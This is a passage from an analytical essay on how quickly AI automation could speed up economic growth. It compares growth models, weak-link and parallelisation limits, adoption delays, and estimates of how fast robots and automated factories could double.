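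Software research effort rises by f_S percent, so software improves by f_S · r_S percent. Likewise, chips improve by f_H · r_H percent and other technology by f_A · r_A percent. The improvement in other technology makes the whole economy more productive. People invest part of the extra output in machines and buildings, which raise output again. The total gain is the initial gain divided by 1−α. If α is 0.4, an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16% and so on, for a total of about 1.67%.

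AI also helps produce goods and services directly. Labour receives the share of income that doesn't go to capital, 1−α, so if AI performs a share f_Y of the work, a 1% increase in AI labour initially raises output by (1−α) · f_Y percent. Investment multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), bringing it to f_Y percent. If spending on chips grows in line with output, all four terms feed back into AI labour. When they add up to more than 1, a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth accelerates.

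Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company can spend its growing revenue on more chips even if national output hardly changes. So far, though, AI labs have funded their spending mostly from investors rather than revenue.

With the values that Davidson and colleagues use, the condition becomes

f_Y + 1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

The return of 5 for chips matches the β of about 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply. The 0.53 is close to what you get by combining their β of 3.1 for the whole economy with a capital share of 0.4. The return of 1 for software is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and to Forethought's 1.2, but the three software figures are not independent, because Halperin co-wrote both economics papers, and Davidson and Houlden, another co-author of the growth model, produced the 1.2.

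### How much automation it takes

Chip research has such high returns in the model that automating 5% of it has as much effect as automating 25% of software research. The table compares two levels of software automation.

| Contribution | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Half of software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services (f_Y) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Software research (1·f_S) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
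| Chip research (5·f_H) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other research (0.53·f_A) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.33 | 0.83 |

Fully automating software research brings the total to exactly 1 on its own, and modest automation elsewhere raises it above 1. With only half of software research automated, growth does not keep accelerating, but an extra 1% of AI labour still leads to a further 0.83%, then 0.69% and so on, eventually adding up to nearly 6%. If human researchers and other outside inputs keep growing, the loops produce a faster steady rate of growth.

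If AI performed the same share of tasks in every part of the model, the threshold would be about 13%. AI would have to perform 13% of all work in the economy as well as 13% of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

Anthropic's index doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. If Anthropic's shares applied to software research everywhere and AI also did 5% of the work in the rest of the model, counting only the 26% of work that Claude leads would give a total of 0.59. Counting all of the more than 90% in which it at least collaborates would give over 1.2. Most of that work needs close human direction, so the lower total is probably nearer the truth. But f is supposed to measure the tasks AI performs, and AI performs only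 part of a task in which it writes the code and a person chooses the experiment.

The thresholds also depend on the returns to research. The next table shows them with one return at a time set to either end of Forethought's range for software.

| Assumption | Equal automation needed everywhere | Software automation needed with 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Main values | 13% | 67% |
| Returns to chip research of 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 87% |
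| Returns to software research of 0.4 instead of 1 | 14% | Not even 100% is enough |
| Returns to software research of 3.6 instead of 1 | 10% | 19% |

The lower figure for chips is plausible, because the historical figure of 5 includes the contribution of laboratories and equipment, and chips are closer to their physical limits than they were in the 1970s. If the return is only 1, the equal threshold rises from 13% to 28%.

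If all sectors were automated equally, the threshold would hardly depend on the returns to software research, because chips contribute most of the total. But AI labs are automating software first, which makes those returns matter much more. At the low end of Forethought's range, even full automation of software research would not be enough if other sectors were only 5% automated.

The formula also assumes that more AI work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. Tasks that only people can do would weaken the loops, but Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds if automation advances fast enough.

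### Why the threshold gives neither a date nor a common pace

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, the simulation reached a singularity (here meaning infinite growth) within six years.

The six years depend on a level of automation that Anthropic, for one, has not reached, so they are not a forecast from today. In August 2026, Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the company's research. The simulation is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' calibration because Davidson and colleagues studied what would happen after full automation of software research, not whether the partial automation of 2025 and 2026 was enough, which is the question Cunningham and colleagues address.

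We also can't work out a date from a total above 1, because the condition doesn't include a starting growth rate. In the earlier single-field example with a β of −0.25, a technology that started out improving at 40% a year became infinitely good in just under 12 years. If it had started at 4% a year with the same β, it would have taken about 102 years. The condition also leaves out the delays that Forethought describes, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory.

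Technologies would also improve at different rates. If automation were exactly at the 13% threshold everywhere, the model would produce steady growth, with chips improving 5 times as fast as AI software and about 16 times as fast as other technology. If chips improved at their historical 44% a year, other technology would improve by about 2.3% a year, only a little faster than the productivity growth of about 1.6% a year in Bloom and colleagues' data.

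The model combines medicine, energy, agriculture and everything else outside computing into one average, A. For an individual field, the same reasoning gives a long-run improvement rate of r × f × the growth rate of AI labour, if human research effort stays constant and all rates are continuous, like k. The next table uses this formula to show how fast AI labour would have to grow for a field to double its performance every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The table's β values come from Bloom and colleagues' data.

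| Field | β | AI labour growth needed if AI does all the research | If AI does half the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 7% a year | 15% a year |
| Average for the whole economy | 3.1 | 2.9-fold a year | 8.6-fold a year |
| Corn, lower estimate | 4.5 | 4.8-fold a year | 23-fold a year |
| Corn, higher estimate | 7.2 | 12-fold a year | About 150-fold a year |

Some of these rates are close to recent growth rates in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these would increase AI labour about tenfold a year. However, the efficiency estimate is for training models rather than running them, and chip production cannot grow this fast for long.

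If AI labour grew tenfold a year, an average field in which AI did half the research would improve by about 45% a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law. If AI did only 5% of the research, as in the simulation, the field would improve by less than 4% a year. To reach the pace of Moore's law with 5% automation, AI labour would have to grow about two billion-fold every year. In the six-year simulation, most of the economy could therefore not reach that pace until just before the singularity.

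## Why the gains might stay inside AI or arrive late

In Davidson and colleagues' growth model, better software makes AI labour more productive by the same percentage in drug research, chip design and farming. But real AI systems could become much better at writing training code and hardly any better at running a hospital. Even a system that improves at everything may have to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a permit to arrive.

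### Skills that improve AI and little else

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI capability. Narrow capabilities help improve AI algorithms, for example by making training code run faster. Broad capabilities raise output in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve narrow capabilities, which then lead to still better algorithms. This loop can accelerate even if broad capabilities fall behind, because AI research doesn't need them.

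How far broad capabilities lag behind algorithms depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.3% but lowers the pass-through by 0.5%. Once algorithms were 100 times as efficient, their efficiency would be growing about four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would be growing only 40% as fast, so people outside AI labs would see progress slow.

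Such a split could arise because some tasks are much easier to check than others. Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can often test code in seconds, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts. But testing a new way of teaching children to read takes months, and researchers may still disagree about the result. Much of the work on AI algorithms is easy to check, since engineers can time a program or measure the error of a small model.

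Cunningham and colleagues therefore think acceleration is more likely in software, games and mathematics than in every field. They also mention computational chemistry, which could lead to new materials while messier fields make little progress. OpenAI's large batch of mathematical results fits this view.

Even within AI research, progress is uneven. In company reports that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, AI models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. However, the models' research judgement seems to be improving. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic ran this test itself, and good judgement about AI experiments may not carry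 over to farming or surgery.

A narrow acceleration could still broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. An AI with such algorithms could learn a trade on the job without a huge number of scored attempts. AI could also design better training exercises for tasks that are hard to score.

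Nobody has measured the pass-through to broad capabilities well. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with computing power over many orders of magnitude, with no sign that the pass-through is falling. But benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Suppose a project has ten tasks that each take one person a month. If AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project takes five months, so the person can finish twice as many projects. If AI makes nine instantaneous, the project takes one month, a tenfold gain. Further improvement on those nine tasks wouldn't shorten the project, because the tenth would still take a month.

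The overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the tasks:

overall speed = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks and p is the speed at each, starting from 1. When a task becomes infinitely fast, its term in the sum falls to zero, but the other terms stay. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post from the time of GPT-4 on the blog Am I Stronger Yet, applies the same arithmetic to AI research. Automating half the tasks is roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many.

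In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied this reasoning to the whole economy. When machines make some goods very cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further improvements in those goods matter less. Growth then depends more and more on work that is essential and hard to improve. American farming has already shrunk in this way to about 1% of the economy, so even free crops would not make Americans much richer.

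Charles Jones, one of the three economists, calls such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he makes a point similar to Felten's: a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but it does not make that user 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for how much output rises when some tasks become infinitely productive:

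gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of total costs that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution that Nordhaus also used. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
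| All work a person could do remotely on a computer (about a third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The gain from automating most of the economy depends heavily on σ, and there is reasonable evidence that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for machines and workers, and Demirer and colleagues found 0.25 for AI-written code and the human work that follows it. But nobody can yet measure σ for an economy in which machines do 90% of the work.

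In the formula, people also stay idle once AI has taken over their tasks. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). With half of all tasks automated and σ at 0.3, the gain would be 2.7-fold instead of 1.35-fold. But programmers can't quickly become nurses or electricians, so this part of the gain would take years.

Past growth came largely from machines taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task. In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation went half as fast as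 ChatGPT estimated, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future economic growth, with preliminary results. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a version of the fast scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere" has growth of 13% in 2040. At that rate, the economy would double about every six years, compared with two years in Korinek's literal reading of Altman's slogan.

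The best reply to the weak-links argument is that automation doesn't stop. In the ten-task project, output doubles each time the share of the work left to people halves. If that share halved every two years, output would double every two years, the pace of Moore's law. If it shrank by only 2% a year, output would grow by about 2% a year. For growth to accelerate, people's share of the work has to shrink by a larger percentage each year, or disappear. Davidson and colleagues derive a similar minimum pace of automation for their network of fields.

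In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks AI will be more general and will automate tasks sooner than Jones assumes. He notes that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Businesses can sometimes drop a task, as shops stopped having assistants fetch goods when they let customers take them from the shelves. This is harder with the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building.

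If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Yet in their slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years looks the same as it would on the way to full automation. It may therefore be hard to tell from growth figures in the coming decades whether there is such a limit.

### Steps that have to happen in order

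A company that wants to know whether a drug helps people survive for five years has to wait five years. It can recruit patients faster by using more hospitals, use AI to analyse the results on the day they arrive, and test many drugs at once. But if each group of drugs depends on the results of the last, the company can fit only six rounds into thirty years, however many researchers it has.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that most growth models overlook this limit because they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast at any time. He again uses the example of a factory, where engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulation of the assembly line would let them test many changes at once.

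Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. They limit how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. Adding researchers beyond that limit achieves nothing until the tools improve.

The earlier growth equation can illustrate his three cases. Suppose β is 0.5, the number of AI researchers grows in line with the technology, and the technology initially improves by 40% a year.

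| Rise in the ceiling when the technology becomes 1% better | Improvement after 5 years | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more, so all the new researchers are useful | 40-fold | Explodes just before year 6 |
| 0.75%, which is slower than the number of researchers but faster than the difficulty | 8.9-fold | Explodes just before year 12 |
| 0.5%, just enough to offset the growing difficulty | 5.4-fold | Stays at 40% a year |

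If the ceiling rose even more slowly, growth would decline. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so past data cannot show which case applies. The ceiling may never have mattered much before, but it could if AI multiplied the number of researchers within a few years.

Within AI research itself, some steps can't begin until others finish. Training a model involves long chains of calculations, each depending on the one before, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. A lab can't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that even storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

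A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. This should be easier for them than for people, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results directly. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. In the last row of the table, tripling this number would triple the growth rate, which would then stay constant rather than explode.

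Better researchers can also speed up research when adding more researchers wouldn't. An AI with good judgement might need three experiments where people needed ten. AI systems could also come to think in more varied ways. At present, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

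He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. This would work well for software, where a result takes minutes or hours, but it would not show how many rounds of testing a drug or a factory needs.

### Adoption, regulation and data from the physical world

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Methods can improve quickly while the later steps remain slow.

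Electricity is their main historical comparison. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and around half by 1920. At first, owners just replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

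Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in its developer's tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed about two-thirds of cases. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to demand long trials before they trust a new system, even one that is much better.

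Other researchers think adoption could be faster. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. They expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would give companies more reason to automate them. But price was only part of the reason factories were slow to adopt electric motors, since owners also had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff.

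Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within a few years, much faster than factories took up electric motors, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying a tool is different from reorganising work around it. In the executive survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, firms expected AI to raise their productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three years. Politics can also hold back AI itself. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

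Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at once. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, and asks how much each field would gain from extra intelligence. He argues that the gain depends on how much other factors limit the field: the speed of experiments, missing data, problems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the limits of physics.

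For biology, he predicts that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, often by the same few people, and that more talented researchers could make them sooner. CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. He also thinks clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives. A drug with a large, obvious benefit can be tested on fewer patients and in less time.

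Covid vaccines show that trials can go much faster than usual. Companies had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. But governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and the virus was spreading so widely that trials soon had enough infections to compare. A trial of a drug against a slow disease would take longer to collect enough outcomes to compare.

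Sometimes researchers can replace a slow test with a faster one. In the 1990s, American regulators began approving HIV drugs based on the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting for data on deaths. AI could help find more measures like this, but they can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, until a large trial found that some of these drugs made patients more likely to die.

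Amodei's prediction amounts to about a tenfold speed-up. For a single line of research, this is possible only if the steps that AI can't shorten take up no more than a tenth of the time needed today. Trials that take six of a drug's ten years of development far exceed that limit. Biologists could still make ten times as many discoveries a year by pursuing more of them at once, so Amodei's forecast is more plausible for discoveries than for treatments available to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is more plausible for changes in how hospitals work, although AI that could plan and carry out much of the reorganisation would weaken their comparison with electricity.

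A shortage of data could delay the discoveries too. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years. Few fields apart from weather forecasting have records this large and consistent, and researchers in the rest will first have to run experiments or install sensors. A more intelligent AI can help choose which data to collect, but it can't deduce everything about a living cell from what biologists have already published.

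### Which fields should speed up first

If these obstacles are real, the order in which fields benefit depends mainly on how quickly people can test an idea in each field and how many physical or human steps follow. The times in the table are rough.

| Field | Time to test one idea | What would still be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | Seconds to days | Human review, and deciding which results are useful |
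| Chip design and protein design | Hours to weeks, using simulations or existing data | Making the chips, and confirming predictions in the laboratory |
| Batteries, materials and laboratory biology | Days to months | Mass production, and proving that products last |
| Crops and medicines | A growing season for crops, months to years for medicines | Repeated field trials, side effects and approval |
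| Housing, power plants and hospital care | Often years | Construction, permits and changes in how people work |

Delays would vary widely within each group. A laboratory can test a new battery chemistry within weeks, but a carmaker needs to know that the battery will last ten years or more. Software that plans a hospital's shifts could spread much sooner than software that chooses treatments. New antibiotics should arrive well before drugs that slow dementia, because an infection usually responds within days, while dementia takes years to progress.

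## How fast automated factories and robots could multiply

For most technologies, the speed of change depends on building as well as inventing. The United States has about 145 million homes and completes roughly 1.5 million a year. Even if AI designed a perfect house tomorrow, builders would need nearly a century at that pace to replace the existing ones. Power plants, railways and laboratories for testing new drugs also take years to build.

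Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that once robots can do all the physical work in an economy, production could speed up enormously, because robots could build more robots and the factories that make them, and the new robots could do the same. Forethought expects this to begin after AI has automated desk work. It also expects the process to be slower than the improvement of AI itself, because millions of robots would take years to make, while a lab can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as the model is trained.

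Building more robots does not in itself improve the technology, since a thousand identical robots do no more per dollar than one. But fast production brings inventions into use sooner and, as Wright's law describes, tends to lower costs.

### Human workers under AI direction

At first, people would still do the manual work and AI would direct it. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, and top firms are about 3 times as productive as average firms. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives a 9- to 12-fold increase in output.

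But these factors overlap. Top firms do better partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, and advice can't supply the machines. Extra workers also need equipment, since two welders can't use the same torch at the same time. If better management multiplied output by 1.5 instead of 3, and the extra workers raised it by half instead of doubling it, the total gain would be between three- and fivefold, and even a tenfold gain would happen only once.

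### The first doubling

Growth could continue without more people once robots did all the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would then take to double, assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to control it.

An estimate by Forethought compares what factories produce with the equipment they use. According to its figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Forethought's post prints both figures as billions, which cannot be right. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses BEA records that put all private equipment and structures at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of that, which is plausible.

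If all that output were new factories and machines, manufacturing could reproduce its capital in 5.4/2.6, or about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less. It assumes that running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour costs it leaves out, and that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which nobody has been able to test.

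If AI management instead added nothing, people consumed half of the output, and 8% of the capital wore out each year, manufacturing would gain $1.3 trillion of capital a year and lose about $0.4 trillion. Its capital would grow by 16% a year and double in a little under five years.

Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover a $100,000 price in five months. Binder (2026) estimates six weeks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, mainly because he assumes a cheaper robot.

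| Assumption | Forethought | Binder | A less favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Around the clock | Around the clock | 16 hours a day |
| Productivity | Twice the average worker | One worker paid $30 an hour | The average worker |
| Value of a year's work | $240,000 | About $260,000 | $80,000 |
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Time to pay for itself | 5 months | 6 weeks | 15 months |

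Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short. A robot's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories also had to double every two years, each robot's price would have to cover about five times as much of that cost. Building a factory in weeks would cost even more. Forethought therefore raises the doubling time to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half of a robot's cost. The result is about a year, but Forethought trusts this method less than the comparison of output with capital.

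Both payback calculations value a robot's work at today's wages. As robots became plentiful, their work would sell for less, and robots would also become cheaper to make. A payback time in dollars is therefore a poor guide to how quickly robots could physically copy themselves.

Binder's main method deals with this better. He uses input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. For an economy with a single industry that reinvests everything, the fastest possible growth rate is

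g = (1 − a − d)/b

Here a is the value of the materials and energy used up in making a dollar's worth of output, d is the value of the equipment worn out in making it, and b is the value of the equipment needed to produce a dollar's worth of output a year. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the economy grows 50% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 17 months.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 American industries together, plus two more that supply robots and computing. He finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency and people consume nothing. The doubling time rises to 2.2 years if people consume as much as a standard economic model suggests. Both figures allow for construction delays and for mining that needs twice as much equipment.

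This supports Forethought's one-year figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on BEA data about capital and assume that robots and AI can do every job.

Binder's figures also describe an economy that already consists largely of mines, machine shops and power plants. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, he simulates the change to that economy from today's, which mostly makes consumer goods and services. In the most plausible cases, energy production doubles in four to five years and doubles again about two years later.

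### Why later doublings could be shorter

If technology stayed the same, the number of robots would grow at a constant percentage rate. That rate would rise if robots followed an experience curve, taking less work and material to make as more were built. If a robot takes half as much work and material to make, the same robots can make twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after between one and five doublings in the number of robots.

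If the doubling time halves every three doublings, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. The table starts with a million robots and a doubling time of one year.

| Doublings so far | Robots | Time for the next doubling | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 12 months | 0 |
| 3 | 8 million | 6 months | 2.4 |
| 6 | 64 million | 3 months | 3.6 |
| 9 | 512 million | 6 weeks | 4.2 |
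| 12 | 4 billion | 3 weeks | 4.5 |

On paper, this superexponential growth makes the number of robots infinite before the end of the fifth year.

Forethought's figure of three doublings comes from Bloom and colleagues' β for the whole economy, which is based on research effort rather than units produced. But a typical experience curve also halves costs after about three doublings of cumulative production. If only half of that fall came from production itself, as Lafond and colleagues found for wartime factories, halving costs would take six doublings. The number of robots would then take 4.6 years to reach 64 million, instead of 3.6.

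Lower costs also don't shorten every delay. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder gives as an example of the best current practice. By the third doubling in the table, the entire stock of robots and factories has to double in about that time. After that, factories would have to be built faster than any comparable plant so far.

### Robots so far

According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, growing about 12% a year. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the next doubling would take eight years. Doubling in one year would be a sharp break from this record. But most of these robots repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance, so the record reflects factories' demand for such machines more than the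 world's capacity to make them.

Humanoid robots are still rare. Forethought estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 in total, and the research firm Omdia put shipments that year at about 13,000. But they are becoming affordable. In August 2026, Binder reported that the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized model for around $13,500 and that Tesla was aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

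Binder thinks hardware is no longer the main obstacle, because people have long done skilled work, including surgery, through remote-controlled machines. AI control is improving, and robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Maintaining a steelworks is much harder, and no group of robots has yet built and run a factory without people.

Binder compares his simulation with an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. To reach even 5 million from 13,000 in 2025, production would have to more than triple every year. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years, according to Forethought. But those industries could draw workers, power and materials from an economy many times their size. Robot makers could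 do the same only until robots made up most of the economy.

### Ores, energy and land

Miners already work with poorer ores than they once did. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy five times the size of today's, the poorest ores in use would contain 0.25%, and mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment. At ten times today's size, the grade would approach about 0.1%, below which copper is scattered through ordinary rock and could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder finds that poorer ores would barely slow the first few doublings.

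Energy is a more serious limit. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would badly damage the climate. Binder thinks an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels repay the energy used to make them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder puts this payback time at 1.6 years for today's panels in an economy that runs entirely on them, so such an economy couldn't double in less than about 13 months.

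Land would limit growth in another way, because robots can't make more of it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do all the work and land receives 5% of income. A 1% increase in machines then raises output by 0.95%. If output grows at rate g and the stock of machines grows in line with it, then

g = technology growth + 0.95g

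so g is 20 times the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. If land's share were 20%, output would grow by only 5% a year. Either way, the growth rate stays constant instead of rising, and without better technology growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, but that share could grow if land became scarce compared with everything else.

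### Permits, rare parts and buyers

Binder's faster estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays and that every building goes up as fast as the fastest examples so far. Real projects can be much slower, as the delays at the Vogtle nuclear plant show. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment, but argues that some country would allow the robots and become so rich that others would follow. This is a good argument that regulation wouldn't stop deployment permanently, but it is less convincing about speed, because a permissive country would still need equipment from countries that might restrict exports.

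A shortage of a single part, such as one kind of bearing or chip, could also stop the production of robots, even if steel were almost free. A commenter on Part 1 suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chip plants make up only a small share of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow construction by building more plants at once. But he conceded that the tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. For example, only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a table that groups it with other machinery makers cannot show how quickly ASML could expand.

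Growth also depends on demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only a little over three doublings, about as many as it takes to halve costs under Forethought's middle assumption. Growth beyond that would need new things to buy or a contest between states or companies, such as an arms race in which each side keeps building because the other does.

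A note introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since input-output tables cannot show whether robots will learn to do every job or whether governments will let them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that AI will speed up science and technology, but forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower than people who expect explosive growth do.

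### How short a doubling could become

In the last stage Forethought describes, very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. Small things can generally copy themselves faster, and some bacteria double within hours. Forethought thinks bacteria may be too simple to be a model for machines that have to rebuild a whole economy, so it uses animals with brains instead. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

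Flies and rats show that complex, self-copying machinery can multiply this fast when it has plenty of food. But that food is sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have made. Robots would have to start from ore and sunlight, and also reproduce the mines, smelters and power lines that supply them. Algae are a closer comparison because they grow from light, water and simple chemicals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. Yet as Binder notes, algae can't generate electricity or build large, stable structures.

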